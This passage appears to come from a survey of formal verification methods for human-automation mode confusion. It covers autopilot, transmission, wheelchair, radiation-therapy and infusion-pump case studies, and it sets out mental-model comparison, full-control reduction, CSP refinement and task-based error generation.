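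A tool that keeps the two descriptions separate makes this kind of mistake harder to make. Bredereke and Lankenau (2004), in *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions*, point out that Rushby coded the machine and the mental model as a single set of rules. They prefer Bettina Buth's approach, which redid the MD-88 case in CSP, a language for describing processes that interact through events. Its checking tool, FDR, takes two separate processes and tests whether one is an acceptable implementation of the other. According to Bredereke and Lankenau, Rushby later agreed that such tools suit the problem better.

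Bredereke and Lankenau also think that Rushby's test for equality is too strict. Under their definition, a pilot is not confused if she knows that she cannot predict exactly when levelling will begin, but an equality test would count her uncertainty as a mismatch. They therefore test in one direction only, checking whether the machine ever behaves in a way her model rules out. They suspect that others insisted on equality because most model checkers can test only for that.

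### A forgetful pilot and a light

So far the simulated pilot has a perfect memory. Rushby adds a rule called "whoops", which can flip ideal capture at any moment, so a pilot whose belief was correct then believes the opposite. With this rule the invariant fails in many places, as expected.

Rushby then adds a light that is on exactly when capture is armed. Before each of her four actions, the pilot looks at the light and sets ideal capture to match it. The invariant still fails, because her belief can be wrong between a lapse and her next look. Rushby argues that this does no harm, because she needs an accurate belief only when she acts, so that she can predict what her action will do. He replaces the invariant, which Murφ checks after every event, with assertions, which it checks only at the end of the four rules for pilot actions. Murφ then reports no errors, as long as the capture button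 still does nothing during levelling.

Most of this result follows from the assumption that the pilot looks. When she selects airspeed, vertical speed or hold, the autopilot leaves levelling mode, so the assertion only requires ideal capture to equal capture armed, which it does because she has just copied one from the other. The same three assertions would pass on the original autopilot with its fault uncorrected. The MD-88 already had something close to Rushby's light. Its mode display showed "ALT" while capture was armed and went blank a tenth of a second before the captain turned the wheel.

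Checking only after actions also misses mistaken beliefs that lead the pilot to do nothing. Suppose capture is off, but a lapse makes the pilot believe it is on. She waits for the aircraft to level off, but it climbs through the target altitude. No assertion fails, because no pilot rule has run. Rushby describes a further check, which requires the autopilot to be in hold mode when the aircraft reaches the altitude and ideal capture ends. He notes that this check passes only if there are no "whoops" events.

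His relaxation is reasonable for checking whether a button will do what the pilot expects, but it is unsuitable where doing nothing can be a mistake. With a weapon in automatic mode, for example, the operator's belief has to be right even when she presses nothing.

### Why a formula is not enough

An analyst could skip the second state machine and write the pilot's expectation as a formula, as Butler and colleagues did with their claims about flight guidance. Leveson and Palmer described the expectation in words that seem to invite this. The pilot links arming capture with eventually reaching the altitude and holding it. Temporal logic has operators for "always" and "eventually", so a first attempt might be:

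always (capture armed ⇒ eventually hold at the set altitude)

This is false even of a perfect autopilot, since the pilot may cancel capture on the way. Rushby says that the exception is hard to state in temporal logic. A simple version just adds "or the pilot disarms it", but the same button arms capture on one press and disarms it on the next. The effect of a press therefore depends on whether the number of earlier presses was odd or even, which the standard temporal logic of sequences cannot express from the presses alone. The formula could refer to the autopilot's own record of whether capture is armed, but that is what the pilot may be wrong about. A state machine can keep track with one variable that flips at each press.

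The word "eventually" causes a different problem. Nothing in Rushby's model forces the aircraft to reach any particular altitude, so a model checker would return a useless counterexample in which the pilot presses buttons forever and the aircraft never gets there. To exclude it, the analyst would have to model how climbing changes altitude. The invariant avoids this because it compares modes at each moment, regardless of where the aircraft ends up.

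Many expectations are simple enough to write as invariants. Crow and colleagues modelled the A320's speed protection with six variables and about ten rules, and required that a descending aircraft never switch to the mode for an open climb. Murφ found the unexpected climb in their model of Airbus's original design, but no problem in their model of the later change. They also tried a mental model that left out the rare switch to a climb, and it differed from the autopilot in the same situation. Modelling the pilot's expectations as a second machine therefore added little in this case, but it is more useful when those expectations depend on what the pilot did earlier.

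Rushby also gives a psychological argument for representing the operator's mental model as a second state machine. Psychologists and artificial intelligence researchers turned to mental models because logical rules described human thinking poorly. That is a reason not to represent the operator's thinking as logical formulas, but it doesn't show that people think in small state machines. In *Modeling the Human in Human Factors*, Rushby (2001) concedes that it is uncertain whether operators picture a logical system as states or as chains of actions that lead to particular goals. Some experiments favour chains of actions, though this may depend on how well the operator understands the system.

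### Whose mental model is it?

Researchers cannot inspect a mental model directly, so they interview operators, observe them or give them questionnaires. Bredereke and Lankenau call this work notoriously difficult and expensive. The models also keep changing as people learn and forget, and during a task people use only the knowledge that seems relevant to it. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) still describes extracting an accurate model from an operator as a challenge.

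Rushby replies that he is looking for error-prone designs and does not need any particular pilot's model. Rushby and colleagues add that one pilot's model would reveal only that pilot's problems. A generic model can come from a training manual, which exists partly to give pilots a mental model, or from a plain requirement, such as that a button should work as a toggle. In his 2001 paper, Rushby argues that most reported surprises come from automation so badly designed that no plausible model could predict its behavior, rather than from a pilot's odd misconception.

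Rushby's best case for this is a Boeing 737 autopilot example, which *Analyzing Cockpit Interfaces Using Formal Methods* (2001) took from work by Asaf Degani and colleagues. An aircraft is climbing at a set rate towards 27,000 feet. At 25,000 feet the autopilot enters capture mode, which corresponds to levelling on the MD-88. At 26,000 feet the pilot dials in a new altitude.

Experience might lead pilots to form a "folk model" in which the aircraft always goes to the new altitude. The training manual suggests instead that changing the altitude returns the autopilot to vertical speed mode, so the climb stops at the new altitude only if the aircraft has not already passed it.

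| New altitude (feet) | What the aircraft does | Folk model | Manual's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27,500 | Climbs to it and levels off | Correct | Correct |
| 26,500 | Climbs to it and levels off | Correct | Correct |
| 25,500 | Descends to it and levels off | Correct | Wrong, predicts a climb without limit |
| 24,500 | Climbs without limit | Wrong, predicts a descent | Correct |

The autopilot compares the new altitude with the altitude at which it entered capture mode, 25,000 feet in this example. The mode display does not show that number, so no mental model built only from displayed information can be right every time, and combining the two models does not help. A pilot could in theory watch for the mode change and memorise the altimeter reading, but Rushby rightly considers this an unacceptable way to fly an aircraft.

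In 1989, a crew encountered the situation in the last row of the table. They were climbing through 26,500 feet to 27,000 when a controller told them to descend to 24,000. They dialled in the new altitude, but the aircraft kept climbing at about 300 feet per minute. Neither pilot noticed until the controller asked for their altitude, which was 28,500 feet. Rushby's reply to the objection is convincing for a case like this, because the fault exists whatever the crew believed.

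In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked airline pilots to explain several events, including one very like this. Of the 89 pilots who gave usable answers about that event, 44 gave only correct explanations, 37 gave no correct ones, and eight gave a mixture. Flying experience did not predict how well they did. About half the pilots therefore had a workable explanation of the behaviour, but the question had already described the climb, and explaining it is easier than predicting it in the cockpit.

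Mauro and colleagues attribute the climb to an autopilot that ignores new inputs once it is in capture mode. But an autopilot that only ignored new inputs should have levelled off at the old altitude. The 737 in Rushby's account does respond to the new altitude, by abandoning the capture. Aircraft types may differ here, but the discrepancy makes it hard to assume that everyone shares one plausible model of capture mode.

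The study also shows that researchers can learn something about mental models by asking, which weakens the objection that these models are inaccessible. The harder problem is that pilots differ. Rushby's reply works well when a plausible model disagrees with the machine, because the designer then has a sequence of events to examine, and even a model that few pilots hold may reveal a real fault. It works poorly when the two agree, since pilots may believe something else and the designer has learned much less.

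He proposed a design procedure that partly closes this gap. Designers first write a mental model from the draft manual and revise the design until the two agree. They then simplify the model in the way that Javaux thinks experience does, and check again. A simplified model that passes can become the basis of the training manual. The designers' aim is then to build a machine that pilots can understand with a simple model, rather than to guess what pilots think. The procedure depends on Javaux's account being right, and the evidence for that account is thin.

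A recent alternative is to derive the model of the person from a simulation. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) starts with ACT-R, a computer model of human memory, attention and action. A learning program builds a small state machine from ACT-R's behaviour. The researchers then use the state machine to compute a strategy for the automation, and test that strategy on the full simulation. This avoids writing the human state machine by hand, but the learned one can be no more realistic than ACT-R.

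### When the search finds nothing

Rushby presents his method as a way to look for faults, not to prove that a system has none. His own check that found no faults covers one mental model and one simplified autopilot. He says he has no idea whether his rules match the real MD-88, and that his aim was to explain the approach.

The invariant also compares only whether the climb has a limit. Rushby intended hold mode to suspend capture until the pilot resumed the climb. But his rule for switching to levelling near the capture altitude has no exception for hold mode, so in the final model an aircraft in hold mode can start levelling. A level aircraft does not normally get nearer to another altitude, so this may never happen in flight. If it did, the pilot would see the aircraft leave the altitude she had told it to hold. The program reached this transition but reported no error, because capture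 was armed before and after it, as the pilot believed.

Other causes of confusion are outside the model. Rushby lists difficulty recalling the right mental model and excessive demands on attention. Bredereke and Lankenau add a pilot's mistakes in working through the right model, such as following a rule that is not in it. The "whoops" rule covers one small part of this, a wrong belief about a single variable, and does not account for how busy the pilot is or how long ago she armed capture.

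Rushby suggested several extensions. An analyst could compare a mental model learned on the A320 with the logic of the A340 to find what pilots need to relearn when they change aircraft. The size of the simplest model that tracks a machine's behavior could serve as a rough measure of how hard the machine is to operate. A pilot and an air traffic controller could each have their own model of the same situation, and the program could also search for events after which the two people disagree.

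## Testing whether a display tells the operator enough

Rushby's comparison depends on a guess about what the operator believes, and a designer who guesses wrong may miss a fault. Asaf Degani and the computer scientist Michael Heymann instead asked whether any operator, however well trained and whatever they actually believe, could predict what the machine will do from what the display shows. If nobody could, the designer has to change the display or the machine, because an operator cannot learn from a manual what the machine is currently doing.

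### Eight gears and one lever

Degani and Heymann's method starts from four descriptions:

- the machine model, a state machine of what the system really does
- the mental model, which they call the user model, as a second state machine
- the display, which determines which of the machine's states and events the operator can perceive
- the task specification, which lists the machine states that the operator has to tell apart.

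In *A Bisimulation-Based Approach to the Analysis of Human-Computer Interaction*, Combéfis and Pecheur (2009) borrow Heymann and Degani's example of a large vehicle's semi-automatic transmission. It has three gears at its low level, two at medium and three at high. The driver pushes a lever up for a higher level and pulls it down for a lower one. Within a level, the transmission shifts gears automatically as the speed changes, and the driver can hear the shifts. The driver needs to know the level but not the gear.

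The difficulty is in the low level, where pushing the lever leads to medium from first or second gear but straight to high from third.

The obvious mental model has three states, one for each level. A driver with this model knows that a push from low leads to medium or high, but not which one. To test the model, an analyst runs it alongside the machine and records every pair of states that the two can reach together. Degani and Heymann call the result the composite model. These are some of its pairs.

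| What happens | Machine | Driver believes | What the driver gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Low, first gear | Low | Nothing |
| Transmission shifts up twice | Low, third gear | Low | Nothing yet |
| Driver pushes the lever from first gear | Medium | Medium | Nothing |
| Driver pushes the lever from first gear | Medium | High | The level, and that another push is possible |
| Driver pushes the lever from third gear | High | High | Nothing |
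| Driver pushes the lever from third gear | High | Medium | The level, and that another push is impossible |

The analyst then searches the composite for three defects. An *error state* is a pair in which the machine is in one mode and the operator believes it is in another, as in the fourth and sixth rows. In a *blocking state*, the machine can do something that the mental model leaves out. The fourth row is also a blocking state, because the machine would accept another push and the driver thinks it would not. In an *augmenting state*, the mental model includes something that the machine will not do, as in the sixth row.

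Blocking and augmenting states can also occur when the operator is right about the mode. Combéfis and Pecheur give a mental model of the transmission that always has the correct level but leaves out the sequence of two upshifts followed by a push of the lever. A driver with this model would be surprised that the sequence works.

If this driver is taught only that a push from low always leads to medium, she will stop hesitating, but she will be wrong whenever the transmission is in third gear. She can count the shifts she hears, or the designer can fit a light that comes on in third gear. Either would tell her when the transmission is in third, but counting depends on her memory.

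### The same defect in an autopilot

Degani and his colleagues' aviation case was the airliner autopilot in which dialling a new altitude during capture can start a climb without limit. The display shows the pilot that the autopilot is in capture, but not which of two ways it will respond to dialling. The composite therefore has a reachable error state, a pair in which the pilot expects the aircraft to level off while the machine is climbing in vertical speed mode.

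When Rushby analysed the same autopilot, he had to model more of the aircraft's motion than he had for the MD-88 and the A320, because the response depends on both the modes and where the aircraft was when capture began.

Whether this interface passes depends on whether the analyst assumes that the pilot can memorise the altimeter reading when capture begins. An analyst who assumes perfect memory can pass a display that no crew could use. The transmission raises the same issue in a milder form, because a driver with nothing else to do can reasonably be asked to count to three.

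### Computing the smallest adequate mental model

Testing mental models one at a time cannot show that every possible one fails. Heymann and Degani therefore proposed an algorithm that derives, from the machine and the task, which machine states the operator must be able to tell apart. It merges states that the operator can safely treat as one. Combéfis and Pecheur reworked this idea using standard techniques from the theory of state machines. Their procedure first merges as many states as possible, then splits groups only where necessary. It applies to the transmission as follows.

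| Step | Groups | Reason for the next split |
|---|---|---|
| Group states that accept the same lever movements | Low 1–3; medium 1–2; high 1–3 | A push from low 3 leads to high, but from low 1 or 2 it leads to medium |
| Separate low 3 | Low 1–2; low 3; medium 1–2; high 1–3 | An upshift from low 1 stays in its group, but from low 2 it leads to low 3 |
| Separate low 1 from low 2 | Low 1; low 2; low 3; medium 1–2; high 1–3 | None, so the procedure stops |

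The result has five states instead of eight. First and second gear respond to the lever in the same way, but the driver has to tell them apart to know whether the next upshift she hears brings her to third. She does not need to distinguish the gears within medium or within high, so each of those ranges becomes a single state.

Such a mental model gives the operator what Combéfis and Pecheur call *full control*. They divide the machine's events into commands, which the operator gives, observations, which the machine produces and the operator perceives, and internal events, which the operator cannot perceive. Let Aᶜ(s) be the set of commands available in state s, and Aᵒ(s) the set of observations possible there. Take any sequence of commands and observations that can bring the machine to a state m and the mental model to a state u. Full control requires that

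Aᶜ(u) = Aᶜ(m) and Aᵒ(m) ⊆ Aᵒ(u).

The operator must always know exactly which commands are available, and the machine must never produce an observation that the mental model excludes. A model checker can test both conditions as an invariant by searching for a reachable pair (m, u) that breaks either one.

A mental model can contain every sequence that the machine can perform and still fail full control. The three-state model of the transmission contains them all because it allows a push from low to lead to either level. It fails full control because, after the push, the driver may be wrong about whether she can push again.

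The two conditions treat commands and observations differently because the operator must choose her commands but only has to observe what the machine does. A driver who puts a ticket into the machine at a car park exit cannot predict or control whether the barrier will rise or a red light will come on, but she will see whichever happens. If the machine changed which of two buttons would work next without showing her, she could not tell which to press. Full control therefore lets the operator be uncertain about what the machine will do, provided the uncertainty is resolved before it affects her commands.

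This tolerance allows the mental model to include observations that never come. Combéfis and Pecheur defend this by treating an event that never occurs as one the machine delays indefinitely. But a pilot waiting for an aircraft to level off could have an accident if it never does. The test would detect this problem only if the analyst also included an event such as "aircraft passes the set altitude", which the pilot's model excludes.

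### What the analyst has to declare as a mode

Full control concerns which commands work and which observations may follow. It does not require the operator to know the mode, so Combéfis and Pecheur define a second property. A mental model is *mode-preserving* if its mode matches the machine's after every sequence that the operator can perceive. Neither property implies the other, but the reduction can produce a model with both if the analyst specifies the modes and the reduction never merges states from different modes.

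This choice matters for weapons. Suppose a launcher has the same buttons, with the same effects, in semi-automatic and automatic mode, and the only difference is that it may fire unprompted in automatic. An unprompted launch is an observation, and full control allows two states to merge even if only one of them can produce a given observation. The smallest mental model could therefore treat both modes as one. The method would require the operator to know which mode is active only if an analyst declared them as separate modes.

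A domestic air conditioner shows the same dependence on a smaller scale. Combéfis and Pecheur modelled one from its user manual, with four modes (off, cooling, humidity control and fan) and five settings each for temperature and humidity. Their prototype program reduced the model from 154 states and 885 transitions to 27 states and 150 transitions. The user can ignore fan speed, the swing of the vents, and whether the unit is actively cooling or resting. Users might well care about fan speed, but it was not among the declared modes and doesn't affect which buttons work.

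The user needed to know the temperature setting only because the model made the "up" and "down" buttons unavailable at some settings. If the analyst instead describes those presses as possible but without effect, the user no longer needs to know the temperature, and a smaller mental model is enough. The second description is more literal, since a person can press a real button at any time, but it can hide a serious problem. For example, the officer on the Manawanui could always give an order to the thrusters, but he needed to know whether the order would have any effect.

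### When no mental model is good enough

Suppose the engine is so loud that the driver cannot hear the transmission shift. The gear changes within each level are then internal events. She starts in low and pushes the lever once. The transmission may now be in medium, where it accepts another push, or in high, where it does not. Her mental model cannot match both sets of commands after the same perceived event. Training and manuals cannot fix this problem, because even a driver who knew the whole design would not know which gear the transmission was in.

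Combéfis and Pecheur turn this into a general condition. Whenever the same perceived sequence can lead to two different machine states, the operator must be able to treat those states as one. If the condition holds, merging the states gives the smallest mental model that allows full control. If it fails, the designer can make the hidden event perceptible or change the machine so that the event no longer matters. The light that hid test mode on the weapons control panel fails a similar condition if the operator has to know the mode, because she sees the same thing whether or not test mode is on.

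A negative result of this kind is stronger than a mismatch found by Rushby's method, because it rules out every mental model, not just a plausible one. It still depends on the analyst's list of what the operator can perceive. The published prototype could handle commands and observations but not yet internal events, which cause many of the problems the method is meant to find.

*State Event Models for the Formal Analysis of Human-Machine Interactions*, by Combéfis, Giannakopoulou and Pecheur, extends the framework to models that describe states as well as events. The extension came from applying the framework to a realistic model of an autopilot. An earlier version could represent the events that the operator perceives but had no direct way to represent a gauge or an indicator light. Adding lights raises the nontrivial question of whether the operator reads the light before giving a command,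 after it, or both.

A positive result also needs careful interpretation. Maudoux, Pecheur and Combéfis, in *Learning Safe Interactions and Full-Control*, note that full-control models describe what a perfect operator would know, but not how anyone could learn it. They study how to divide such a model into parts that can be taught separately. Even the smallest adequate model may be too large for a person to remember, and the air conditioner's 27 states suggest that this could easily happen on a machine with more than a handful of buttons.

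### Putting the operator's senses into the definition

In all of this, an operator registers every event that the display shows. Bredereke and Lankenau drop that assumption by giving the senses a description of their own. In a slightly simplified notation, there is no mode confusion when

SENSEᴹ(REQᴹ) ⊑ SENSE(REQ).

REQ is the behaviour of the machine and its surroundings. SENSE maps events in the world to what reaches the user's mind. REQᴹ is the user's mental model of the machine, and SENSEᴹ is the user's understanding of their own senses, including the limits of those senses. The left-hand side is therefore what the user expects to perceive, and the right-hand side is the machine as the user perceives it.

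The symbol ⊑ stands for *failures refinement*, a relation from CSP, the process language that Buth used for the MD-88. In CSP, a *failure* is a sequence of events together with a set of events that the process may refuse next. The relation holds if every sequence and every failure on the right is also possible on the left. For example, after someone dials a number, a phone must produce either a ringing tone or an engaged tone, and must not start ringing itself. A user who expects one of the two tones, without knowing which, is not confused by either. Silence would confuse them, because in their model the phone cannot refuse both tones, but a check for full control would not detect the problem.

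Bredereke and Lankenau also limit the definition to what matters for safety. They simplify both sides of the formula before comparing them, and count a mismatch as mode confusion only if it remains after simplification. A mismatch in the unsimplified versions is an automation surprise. For their robotic wheelchair, they replaced speeds between −42 and 84 centimetres a second with the values "standstill", "slow" and "fast". Forward and backward speeds could share a value because the situation turned out to be symmetrical.

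They derive three causes of mode confusion from the parts of the formula. Missing an event makes SENSEᴹ differ from SENSE, wrong knowledge makes REQᴹ differ from REQ, and an unsuitable simplification distorts the mental model when the user concentrates on safety. Their later article adds a fourth cause, in which the user has the right simplified model but makes a mistake in following it, for example through a lapse of memory. The formula cannot reveal this cause because it compares the models, not how well the user follows them.

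### A wheelchair that takes over

The wheelchair, called Rolland, was a commercial model that the University of Bremen fitted with a computer, a ring of sonar sensors and a laser range finder. The user steers with a joystick. If the path ahead is blocked, the software infers from the joystick which side the user wants to pass on and steers around the obstacle. It then returns to the original heading unless the user has moved the joystick. The user directly commands neither the detour nor the return, so both are indirect mode transitions.

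The researchers "interviewed" Lankenau to obtain a mental model of the wheelchair, which he had driven a great deal. He could write his expectations directly in CSP. They extracted the machine's behaviour from the source code only afterwards, so that a fresh reading of the code would not influence his answers. His model had four parts: halted, under user control, avoiding an obstacle and steering back. The simplified descriptions of his model and the machine's behaviour came to about 720 lines of CSP without comments, and the researchers compared them using the checking tool FDR.

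| Problem | How it came to light | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| In a curve, the back of the wheelchair swings out towards an obstacle behind the user's head, and the software intervenes for no visible reason | Writing down what the user can see; FDR found it again | Missed observation |
| The user feels the joystick at once but the acceleration only later, and can give a second command before noticing the result of the first | FDR | Missed observation |
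| The user believes that the wheels straighten whenever the commanded speed is zero, but they can turn while the wheelchair stands still | FDR | Wrong knowledge |
| The user's simplified model loses track of the old joystick position, which decides whether the wheelchair steers back | FDR | Wrong simplification |

The last problem appears in the slides of Bredereke's 2002 talk on the work but not in the two researchers' later article. The researchers themselves say the second matters little at six kilometres an hour, because human senses catch up before driving becomes difficult. The third could keep a user from getting past an obstacle. A user who does not know that the wheels turn at a standstill may start moving before steering, and the wheelchair then needs a wider curve.

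Lankenau was wrong about the wheels even though he knew the machine's more obscure properties and had seen its code. He had apparently formed a simpler rule through use, much as Javaux's theory would predict. One expert's mistake is weak evidence for the theory, but it is a good reason not to rely on expertise alone.

After the researchers had dealt with these problems, FDR searched on the order of 100,000 states in one of the checks and proved that no further mode confusion remained. To make the check pass, they had mostly changed the simulated user. They corrected Lankenau's belief about the wheels, assumed that the senses cause no noticeable delay, and gave the user accurate knowledge of his own blind spot. They also proposed a light that would come on whenever the software was avoiding an obstacle or steering back. The proof shows that a suitably informed user need not be confused, but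 not that other wheelchair users would be so well informed.

Correcting the user's knowledge of the blind spot also exposes a weakness in the definition. Once the user knows that the wheelchair may brake for something he cannot see, braking no longer contradicts his expectations, even though he can predict it no better than before. Under this definition, someone who expects anything at any moment can never be confused by any machine.

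Bredereke and Lankenau recognize that uncertainty is harmful, because users have to keep track of several possibilities at once and may lose count. Their first design recommendation is to remove hidden choices by adding a signal for each one. They prefer to treat uncertainty separately from wrong beliefs, which is sensible when explaining what went wrong. But when their formula is used to judge displays, the worst displays can pass, because one that reveals nothing can satisfy the formula as long as the user has learned to expect nothing from it.

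### Which test to use

The three approaches need different inputs and fail in different places.

| Approach | What the analyst must supply | What it finds | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degani and Heymann's composite | Deterministic machine model, mental model, display and task specification | Wrong beliefs about the mode, and actions or changes that are missing or imagined | Problems that appear only under a different mental model |
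| Combéfis and Pecheur's full control | Machine model with events sorted into commands, observations and internal events; modes, if they matter | Machines that no mental model can keep up with | Expected events that never come, and modes that nobody declared |
| Bredereke and Lankenau's refinement | Machine, mental model, senses, and a judgement about what matters for safety | Forbidden events, missing events, and described gaps in perception | Displays so poor that the user has stopped expecting anything |

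For a new design, it makes sense to start with the reduction, because it needs no interviews and may immediately show that the display is inadequate. Once there is a manual or trained users, the other two methods can test what people have learned. Degani and Heymann's stricter comparison is better for finding where an operator cannot predict what the machine will do, while refinement is better for distinguishing ignorance from error.

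A correct display that nobody looks at would pass the first two tests. Degani and his colleagues recognized the problem and remarked that combining events from several displays is not trivial, but a composite that assumes the operator has combined them cannot show how often operators fail to do so. Bredereke and Lankenau's SENSE can include missed events, but only if the analyst knows which events people miss and when. They concede that it would be hard to describe people's tendency to notice only what confirms the mode they think the system is in, and they advise designers to fix perception problems first and verify the rest afterwards.

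That order makes sense for a wheelchair with one missing light, but it is harder to follow in a cockpit, where pilots leave many mode changes unchecked. An analyst could instead turn one displayed event at a time into an internal event and repeat the reduction. If an adequate mental model still exists, a well-trained operator who misses that event should still be able to keep up with the machine. Otherwise, the display should signal the event with more than a small change of text.

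## Modelling operators' tasks, slips and the aircraft's motion

The methods described so far model what operators believe and can see. Most of them let the simulated operator press any button at any time, although real operators follow procedures and depart from them in recognisable ways. They also leave out most of the physics, so they cannot distinguish an aircraft that is fast enough for a manoeuvre from one that is not. Adding procedures, slips and motion makes a model more realistic but harder to search completely.

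### A procedure as a state machine

Human-factors engineers often write procedures as *task models*, which break a goal into activities, then smaller activities, and finally single actions such as pressing a key. *Using Task Analytic Behavior Modeling, Erroneous Human Behavior Generation, and Formal Methods* (Bolton, 2010) gives exact rules for running such a model as a state machine. Bolton developed the notation it uses, the Enhanced Operator Function Model, with his supervisor, Ellen Bass.

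One of his examples is setting the alarm on a digital clock. The user holds down the buzzer button, presses plus or minus until the display shows the right time, and releases the button. Each activity is ready, executing or done. The activity of changing the time moves between these states as follows.

| Change of state | Rule | On the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Ready to executing | Its turn has come, its precondition holds and its goal is not yet met | The buzzer button is down and the display shows the wrong time |
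| Ready to done | Its turn has come and its goal is already met | The display already shows the right time |
| Executing to executing | Its last step is over, its repeat condition holds and its goal is not yet met | One press was not enough |
| Executing to done | Its last step is over and its goal is met | The display shows the right time |
| Done to ready | The whole task has ended, or a larger activity repeats | The user has released the button |

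A program translates these rules for a model checker. The analyst adds state machines for the device, its display and its surroundings, and the model checker searches the combined model.

The procedure limits the search to what a trained person would do. Without that limit, the search can produce useless results. For example, it will always find a crash, because a pilot can always fly into the ground.

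### One wrong key

Trained people also make mistakes. *Generating phenotypical erroneous human behavior to evaluate human–automation interaction using model checking* (Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, 2012) describes a way to generate mistakes automatically by replacing every action in the procedure with a set of options. The simulated operator can perform the action, skip it, repeat it, or perform any other available action before it, after it or in its place. The operator can also perform two steps in the wrong order by skipping one and returning to it later. A counter limits the total number of errors, because an operator who could make any number of them could do anything. The method cannot represent a correct action that comes too early or too late, since its models do not measure time.

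The researchers tried this on a simplified radiation therapy machine, loosely based on the Therac-25, which killed several patients in the 1980s. The machine has an electron mode for shallow tissue and an X-ray mode for deeper tissue. The X-ray mode uses a beam current about 100 times as high and places a spreader in the beam's path to weaken the beam and make it even. The operator presses X or E to choose the mode, checks the treatment data on the screen, presses Enter, waits until the screen shows that the beam is ready, and presses B to fire. The safety rule prohibits firing at X-ray power with the spreader out of place.

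The model checker searched 1,648 states in less than a second and found no violation when the operator made no errors. When the model allowed one error, the checker found this sequence in 44 seconds.

| Operator | Screen | Beam power | Spreader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has to give an electron treatment | Choice of mode | Not set | Out |
| Presses X by mistake | X-ray data | X-ray | In |
| Sees the wrong data and presses "up" | Choice of mode | X-ray | In |
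| Presses E | Electron data | Still X-ray | Out |
| Presses Enter and waits | Beam ready | Still X-ray | Out |
| Presses B | Treatment given | **X-ray** | **Out** |

The operator made one slip and corrected it properly. The patient received an overdose because the spreader moved at once, while the power took time to change. The operator believed the machine was in electron mode, and everything on the screen supported that belief.

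When the researchers excluded this slip from the search, they found no other single error that broke the safety rule. They then changed the design so that the beam becomes ready only at the correct power, and found no violation with up to four errors.

In the original design, the opposite slip can also harm the patient, by giving too little radiation. If the operator presses E when the patient needs X-rays and then corrects the mistake, the machine can fire at the lower power through the spreader. The search could not report this because the safety rule covers only overdoses.

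A search that allowed any key at any time would also have found the overdose, since the machine accepts this sequence of keys. The task model also shows that an operator who follows the procedure never produces the sequence, and that one wrong key is enough to start it. This helps a designer judge how seriously to take the result. As with the MD-88, though, the fault closely resembles a known one.

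A weakness of task models is that the model checker stops exploring a sequence when the machine reaches a situation the procedure does not cover. A real operator would try something else, start again or give up. Confused operators are often in such situations, so the search may stop just as the confusion starts to cause problems.

### More slips at lower cost

The size of the search grew roughly exponentially with the number of errors allowed, because the method adds new activities to the model for each extra error and each activity has three possible states. In one test, the procedure had only two actions, but the operator had 16 to choose from. Allowing eight errors used up the computer's 16 gigabytes of memory.

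Bolton, Molinaro and Houser avoid most of this growth in *A Formal Method for Assessing the Impact of Task-based Erroneous Human Behavior* by keeping the original activities and allowing wrong moves between their existing states. For example, an activity can go straight from ready to done, which skips it. An extra error then adds little more than another value of the counter, and in their tests the search grew roughly in proportion to the number of errors.

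They also applied the method to a procedure in which an Apache helicopter pilot flies to stored locations, identifies targets, asks for clearance by radio and fires. A pilot who made no errors never fired on a friendly target. The researchers then let one activity or action at a time go wrong and found 39 errors that could lead to friendly fire. This took 56 searches and 34 hours in total.

Many of the 39 failures are variations of the same problem. In 23 of them, another step replaces the request for clearance. In two more, the pilot fires by mistake, which is possible with any working trigger. In six more informative cases, the pilot remembers the wrong stored location and gets clearance for it, so permission to attack one target leads to an attack on another. This matches real incidents with Apaches. The researchers had no helicopter on which to test the other failures.

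Both methods treat an unlikely slip the same as a common one. *A formal method for including the probability of erroneous human task behavior* (Bolton, Zheng and Kang, 2021) adds probabilities, which could help designers decide which counterexamples to address first.

### A pump too complicated to check

The radiation machine was a small example. In *Building a Formal Model of a Human-interactive System*, Bolton and Bass study a real product, the Baxter Ipump, which gives patients pain medication within limits that a health care technician programs. They note that a wrongly programmed pump could give an overdose. The pump has simple controls but accepts a wide range of prescriptions, so a model of it has a great many states.

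The first models were too large for the model checker to verify. Bolton describes moving from a representative model of the Ipump to a reduced one, and then to a model of a simpler pump of the same kind. Replacing a modelled operator who could press anything with one who followed the programming procedure made the model less complex, but the checks took longer.

The researchers could therefore analyse the final model partly because it no longer represented the whole Ipump. Finding no problems in that model is little evidence about the features they removed.

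Some models still take a long time to check, despite better methods and computers. When Bolton and colleagues checked a corrected pump design, allowing the operator at most one error, the search covered about 1.2 billion states and took almost three hours. The same check of the corrected radiation machine took 2.7 seconds.

### When the mode is clear but the options are not

Sometimes an operator knows the mode and what each control does but cannot tell whether using a particular control is safe. *Invariance-Preserving Abstractions of Hybrid Systems* (Oishi, Mitchell and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a driver approaching a traffic light that has just turned yellow.

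In their example, the light stays yellow for four seconds and the intersection is 10 metres long. The driver is travelling at the speed limit of 24 metres a second, takes 1.5 seconds to react, and can brake at 4 metres per second squared.

- To stop, she needs 24 × 1.5 = 36 metres before braking and 24² ÷ (2 × 4) = 72 metres while braking, or 108 metres in all.
- To get through, she has 24 × 4 = 96 metres. She has to clear the 10-metre intersection, so she must start within 86 metres of it.

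A driver between 86 and 108 metres from the yellow light can neither stop in time nor get through without breaking the speed limit. The light clearly shows her the mode, but what she can do in that mode depends on her speed and position.

Pilots can face the same problem when they abandon an automatic landing. Oishi, Mitchell and colleagues, including Claire Tomlin and Asaf Degani, studied it in *Hybrid Verification of an Interface for an Automatic Landing* (2002). They used a *hybrid system*, a model that combines modes with continuously changing quantities, here speed, flight path angle and altitude.

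In the model, the aircraft lands with its flaps set to 30, which permits speeds from 108 to 170 knots. To go around, the pilot changes the flaps to 20, which permits 124 to 190 knots, and the autothrottle commands full thrust. At 115 knots the aircraft is within its limits for landing, but it is below the minimum speed for a go-around as soon as the flaps change.

Checking the current speed is not enough, because an aircraft can be within its limits and already certain to leave them. The researchers therefore worked backwards:

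1. They marked every combination of speed, angle and altitude outside the limits as unsafe.
2. They added every combination from which the aircraft would reach the unsafe region even if the autopilot made the best possible use of thrust and angle of attack.
3. What remained was the safe region for that mode. Where the safe regions for landing and going around overlapped, the pilot could do either.

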